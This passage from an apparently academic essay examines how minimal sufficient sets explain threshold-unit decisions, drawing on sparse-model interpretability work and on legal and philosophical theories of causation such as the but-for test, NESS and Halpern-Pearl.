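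Sparse models still have graded units. In one of Gao and colleagues' circuits, the size of an activation represents how deeply a list is nested, and a later step in effect compares it with a threshold. Because the activation is an average over the preceding text, the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute it and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did similarly capable ordinary models. Treating the activation as simply on or off would have hidden this weakness. Another drawback of the method is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

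Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test single connections. They set one weight to zero, find where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. A weight passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

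| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity makes a large difference, but even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no reliable short rule. The test shows when a connection matters, but not which inputs together fix a unit's output.

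### Learned features and attribution graphs

Other researchers leave the language model dense and train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate its layers using rarely active units called features. Many transcoders use an activation function called JumpReLU. In work on vision models, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) defines it as outputting a feature's weighted sum if that sum exceeds a learned threshold and 0 otherwise. An ordinary threshold test therefore determines whether a feature is active, except that a tie leaves it off. Above the threshold, the output still varies with the sum.

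An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another on a particular prompt. Each connection's signed number is the upstream feature's activation multiplied by an effective weight. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the numbers entering a feature add up exactly to its value before the activation function. We could therefore rank these numbers and look for sufficient sets of inputs, as we do for a threshold unit.

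To calculate the effective weights, programs such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) freeze the model's nonlinear steps at their values for that prompt. A set found from these weights is guaranteed only if those steps stay fixed, but changing an upstream feature in the real model could change them, and the weights too. Gao and colleagues add that the weights between features are noisy when we do not restrict them to one prompt.

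Researchers usually prune the graphs by keeping the parts that account for a fixed share of the total effect. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95%. Parts that account for a large share of the effect may not be sufficient for the decision. At B, the contributions to the four-input unit's sum are −4, 3 and 5. The two largest by absolute value, 5 and −4, make up 75% of the total absolute value, but they add up to 1, which is too low for the unit to fire.

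Changing the features in the running model is a more direct test of flipping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) suppresses one group of features and amplifies another, then compares the effect with that of random features matched for number and layer. By default, it multiplies the first group's contribution by −2 and the second's by 20. A feature with a JumpReLU and a positive threshold never has a negative activation, so no prompt could produce the first change. If the output flips, this shows that these features can influence it, but not that any real input would flip it the same way.

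The graphs also contain "error nodes", which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes as standing for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position in the text. If a sufficient set needs an error node, we know how much that node contributed but not what it represents. Working with the model's own neurons would avoid error nodes, but we would still have to find out what each neuron represents. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, another common way to learn features.

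## Does a minimal set explain why the unit decided as it did?

At A = (0,0,1,1), holding I1 and I4 fixed is enough to keep the four-input unit firing, and changing both is enough to stop it. But I2 and I3 also supported the decision and appear in other minimal sets, so I1 and I4 can't be called the reason it fired. Lawyers and philosophers have the same difficulty when several people or events contribute to one harm, and their tests for causes correspond closely to the two kinds of minimal set.

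### The but-for test

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. An input passes this test if changing it alone would have reversed the decision, which means it forms a flip set by itself. I2, I3 and I4 pass at B = (1,0,1,1), and I1 and I3 pass at C = (1,0,0,1). No input passes at A. The unit still fired there because of its inputs, since it does not fire on ten of the sixteen patterns.

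An outcome with more than enough causes is called overdetermined. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either alone would have been enough. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the house would have burned down without it, yet almost everyone regards both as causes.

A popular repair is to describe the outcome in more detail, for example as "destruction by two fires". Wright and Puppe object that this could make anything a cause, even the hat an injured person was wearing. If we ask why the unit fired at A "with a total of exactly 8", all four inputs pass the but-for test. But the same problem arises at B. If we ask why the unit fired there "with a total of exactly 4", I1 passes too, although it pushed against firing.

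The test also matches ordinary speech poorly. The US Supreme Court has held that phrases such as "because of" and "results from" ordinarily imply but-for causation. In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) tested how nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service understood such phrases, and their answers contradicted the Court's view.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Hart and Honoré proposed a weaker test in 1959. Wright developed it in 1985 and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

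For a threshold unit, the inputs that pass are exactly those that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Removing any member of a minimal sufficient set makes that set insufficient, so every member passes. Conversely, if removing input i makes a sufficient set insufficient, every minimal sufficient set inside it must contain i. All four inputs therefore pass at A.

The word "necessary" in the NESS test matters because, as Wright, G'sell and Ferey (2016) point out in *Introduction*, every condition, however irrelevant, would be a cause if it only had to belong to some sufficient set. At B, I1 belongs to the sufficient set {1,2,3,4}, but it fails the NESS test because every sufficient set that contains it is still sufficient without it.

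*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". If Pamela drinks poisoned tea and dies, it is unclear whether the poison and the drinking were sufficient, or whether we must add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. This objection has an exact answer for a threshold unit, because a set of inputs is sufficient if the decision stays the same even when the other inputs take the values least favorable to it.

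Puppe and Wright still disagree about unequal weights. Suppose a motion needs 2N votes, and it gets 2N from one voter and N from another. The heavy voter is sufficient alone, so the light voter belongs to no minimal sufficient set, and Puppe concludes that the light voter's "yes" was not a cause. Wright counts it as a cause, arguing that the heavy voter cast "at least N" votes, and that those N would pass the motion only with the light voter's N. This in effect splits the heavy voter in two. An input that can only be 0 or 1 cannot supply half its weight, so the minimal sets of a threshold unit fit Puppe's version better.

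### Changing the other inputs

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition keeps the but-for question but lets us ask it after changing other conditions. For a single unit, an input is a cause if we can change some of the other inputs without changing the decision, and changing this input would then reverse it. At A, we can switch I2 on, which lowers the total to 6. Switching I1 on would then lower it to 2 and stop the unit, so I1 being off is a cause. The other three inputs are causes for similar reasons.

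*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) no longer allows such changes. Conditions outside the proposed cause can only be held at their actual values, and a cause can consist of several conditions that have to change together. For a single unit, this makes the causes exactly the minimal flip sets. At A, "I1 off and I2 off" is a cause, and each half is only part of a cause.

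Halpern sees merit in both definitions. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If either was enough to start the fire, each is a cause under the original definition but only part of a cause under the modified one. If both were needed, each is a cause under either definition, so only the modified definition distinguishes the two situations.

An input belongs to a minimal flip set exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, so the parts of causes under the modified definition are the inputs that pass the NESS test. The original definition can count more inputs. In one of Halpern's examples, a prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. In fact, the first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third loads and fires. The rule for whether the prisoner dies is a threshold unit with weights 1,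 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2, and the third man's act is the only minimal sufficient set. The original definition also counts the first man's loading, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005 to exclude such cases, and the modified version also excludes them.

In a network, the causes can also depend on the units between the inputs and the output. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so the two throws have the same role in the minimal sets. Halpern's model adds two intermediate variables, which we can write as threshold units. "Suzy hits" fires if Suzy throws, and "Billy hits" fires if Billy throws and "Suzy hits" does not fire. If we hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives without Suzy's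 throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause under any version of the definition. We can't find this difference from minimal sets of the network's original inputs, because those sets depend only on which output each combination of inputs produces.

The legal and structural approaches are also close for more complicated models. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition agrees with Halpern and Pearl's. All the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered meet these conditions. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) shows that an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens combines the NESS test with a requirement that the cause make a difference.

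The tests differ greatly in how much computation they take. The but-for test needs one subtraction. To check a proposed minimal flip set of supporting inputs, we compare the margin with the set's total weight, then with its total weight without the lightest member. But deciding whether a given input passes the NESS test is NP-complete even for a single unit, because it means deciding whether at least one minimal sufficient set contains that input.

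### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns the number of changes into a score. If at least k other conditions must change before a cause passes the but-for test, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In an election won 11–0, five voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1 and each of the five losing voters scores 0.

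| Input | But-for test | NESS test | Modified definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: each of the four | fails | passes | part of a cause | 1/2 |
| B: I2, I3, I4 | passes | passes | cause | 1 |
| B: I1 | fails | fails | neither | 0 |
| C: I1, I3 | passes | passes | cause | 1 |
| C: I2, I4 | fails | fails | neither | 0 |

The score measures how much backup a decision had, and it ignores differences in weight that don't affect the number of changes. I4 and I2 both score 1/2 at A, although one has a weight of 5 and the other 2. I4's score doubles at B only because I1 removes most of the margin. The Responsibility index described earlier uses sufficient sets instead, so it gives I2, I3 and I4 only 1/3 each at B.

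If we are unsure of the facts, we can average the score over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame. Suppose we know that I2 is off and that I3 and I4 are on, but I1 is equally likely to be on or off. I4's degree of blame for the firing is then the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4. Their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral responsibility. Philosophers also debate whether causation comes in degrees at all. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) discuss this question in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, using their own paper as the example.

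### Choosing among many sets

A critic can fairly object that nothing about the unit makes one of A's three minimal sufficient sets the real reason for the decision. All three were present, and each guarantees the decision.

Choosing the smallest set does not explain why the unit decided as it did. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* recommends the smallest set because it is the most concise justification. That is a reason to show {1,4} to a reader first, but it is not evidence that {1,4} did more than {2,3,4} to make the unit fire. For the unit with 20 equal weights and a threshold of 10, with every input on, all 184,756 minimal sets are the same size, so size cannot decide between them. Cooper and Amgoud list the exponential number of explanations among the problems of existing definitions. Their remedy keeps one set from each group that covers the same cases, which is also for the reader's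 convenience.

A better reply is that different sets answer different questions. Darwiche and Hirth define statements of the form "the decision would stick even if this were different, because of that". The "because" part has to be the only minimal sufficient set after the change. At A, every single change leaves exactly one such set:

| Even if | The unit would still fire, because |
|---|---|
| I1 were on | I2 is off, I3 is on and I4 is on |
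| I2 were on | I1 is off and I4 is on |
| I3 were off | I1 is off and I4 is on |
| I4 were off | I1 is off, I2 is off and I3 is on |

A reader who doubts whether I4 was on should therefore see {1,2,3}, even though {1,4} is shorter. This method doesn't always narrow the choice to one set. If we switch off one of the 20 equal inputs, 92,378 minimal sets remain, and "any ten of the nineteen" is a better explanation than any single set.

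The objection succeeds against anyone who presents one set as *the* reason for an overdetermined decision, but not against the whole family of sets. An overdetermined decision is one that has several sufficient sets, just as there were two sufficient fires.

### Leaving out the opposition

At B, I1 was on and lowered the total by 4. This reduced the margin from 5 to 1, which made I2, I3 and I4 each indispensable. The explanation {2,3,4} omits I1, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that I1 was irrelevant.

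The omission is correct if the question is what made the unit fire. I1 fails every test in the table, just as the five people who voted for the loser in a 6–5 election did not cause the winner's victory. But a reader may want to know how close the decision was, or what evidence was outweighed. A person deciding whether to appeal against a refusal needs to know which points were already in their favour.

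We can add this information with little work, because the opposing inputs are easy to identify. A fuller explanation of B would be "The unit fired because I2 was off and I3 and I4 were on, although I1 was on. The margin was 1." The objection is therefore a good reason not to report a sufficient set alone.

Whether an opposing input counts as a cause can also depend on which other values it could have taken. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the original definition, the two losing voters are not causes of the victory. Adding a third candidate who receives no votes makes them causes, because in a closer race they could have helped that candidate to a tie. The modified definition avoids this result. The problem does not arise with 0/1 inputs, because changing an opposing input can only strengthen the decision.

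### What the weights leave to the reader

We can derive the sets from the weights, the threshold and the input, so the most sceptical view is that they add nothing. But a person who has only the weights still has to derive them.

Eight sums are enough to prove that the full list at A is complete. Three of them, one for the worst completion of each set, confirm that {1,4}, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} are sufficient. The other five show that {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} are not sufficient. This settles all sixteen possible sets, because each one either contains one of the first three or lies inside one of the other five. However, someone starting from the weights would first have to find out which eight sums to do.

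A reader who looks only at the weights can also draw wrong conclusions, such as that {3,4} is sufficient at A, or that Luxembourg's vote in the Council of the European Economic Community could have changed a result.

This defence of the sets depends on them being short and few. The complete list for the congressional voting unit has more than a thousand entries. A person can still use a short explanation of one decision, but a list that long is mainly useful to a program.

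### What people understand

Studies of people support short explanations, though mostly by measuring preference. In a meeting-scheduling task reported in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), one group compared explanations of lengths two and three, and another compared lengths two and four. Participants favoured the shorter explanation. The effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 in the first group and about 0.6 in the second, where the difference in length was larger. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) relies on earlier findings of this kind to recommend the more compact types of counterfactual explanation.

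Canizales and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate when explanations contained at most eight concepts, and the largest group preferred fewer than sixteen. The three-vote and six-pixel explanations described earlier are within the eight-concept limit, but the smallest explanations of adult web pages, at 15.1 words on average, exceed it. The comparison is rough, because a pixel carries much less meaning than a concept such as "harbour".

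*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), about software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, distinguishes preferring an explanation from learning from it. It cites a study of self-driving cars in which Omeiza and colleagues compared ordinary "why" explanations with contrastive ones, which explain why one thing happened instead of another. The contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. So flip sets might help with some tasks and not others.

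People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), explanations of restaurant recommendations for groups had little effect on how well participants understood the recommendations. Participants rated their understanding lower after completing six tasks that tested it. A survey asking whether a minimal set "makes sense" would therefore tell us little about whether people understand the unit's decision.

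One study does concern threshold units. In *Learning to Think like a Neuron in Middle School* (2025), Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues observed 21 seventh-graders using Neuron Sandbox, a browser program that simulates a threshold unit with binary inputs. The students adjusted the threshold or the weights until the unit made the required decisions. The problems were hard for students who had not yet studied algebra, and they needed more step-by-step help than the researchers had expected. By the end, they understood the computation and could take a worksheet method for finding a threshold and adapt it to find weights.

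The result bears on the claim that the weights are self-explanatory. They were not for these students, at least at first, but with enough help the students learned to reason from them. The study does not show that minimal sets would have helped, because the students were designing units, not explaining decisions. With 21 students and one teacher, it also provides little evidence about adults or about units with hundreds of inputs.

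A direct test could use the design of *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026). In that study, participants study explained examples of cacti, then classify six new ones without explanations. Some see full explanations, while others see explanations with details removed, clustered together, or both. Removing details resembles giving a sufficient set, and clustering them resembles giving an M-of-N rule. In a version for threshold units, participants could see either the weights or the minimal sets, then predict the unit's decisions on new inputs.

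### Why training produced these weights

All of these tests take the weights as given, so they can show that the unit fired at B because I2 was off and I3 and I4 were on, but not why I4 has a weight of 5. Different weights can also give the same minimal sets, so we can't identify from the sets which weights training produced.

To explain the weights, we have to look at the training data and the training method. For example, a flip set showed that the classifier that separated real from generated digits relied on edge pixels, but the reason was in the generated images. Similarly, a pixel missing from the explanations of Borowski and Choi's digit units may still carry useful information about the digit, because the L1 penalty used in training favoured weights of zero.

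We can also ask causal questions about training, such as whether the unit would have made the same decision if a particular example had been left out. Answering them usually means retraining the unit, and the but-for test can fail for the same reason as at A. If the data contain two copies of an influential example, the decision may change only when both are removed.
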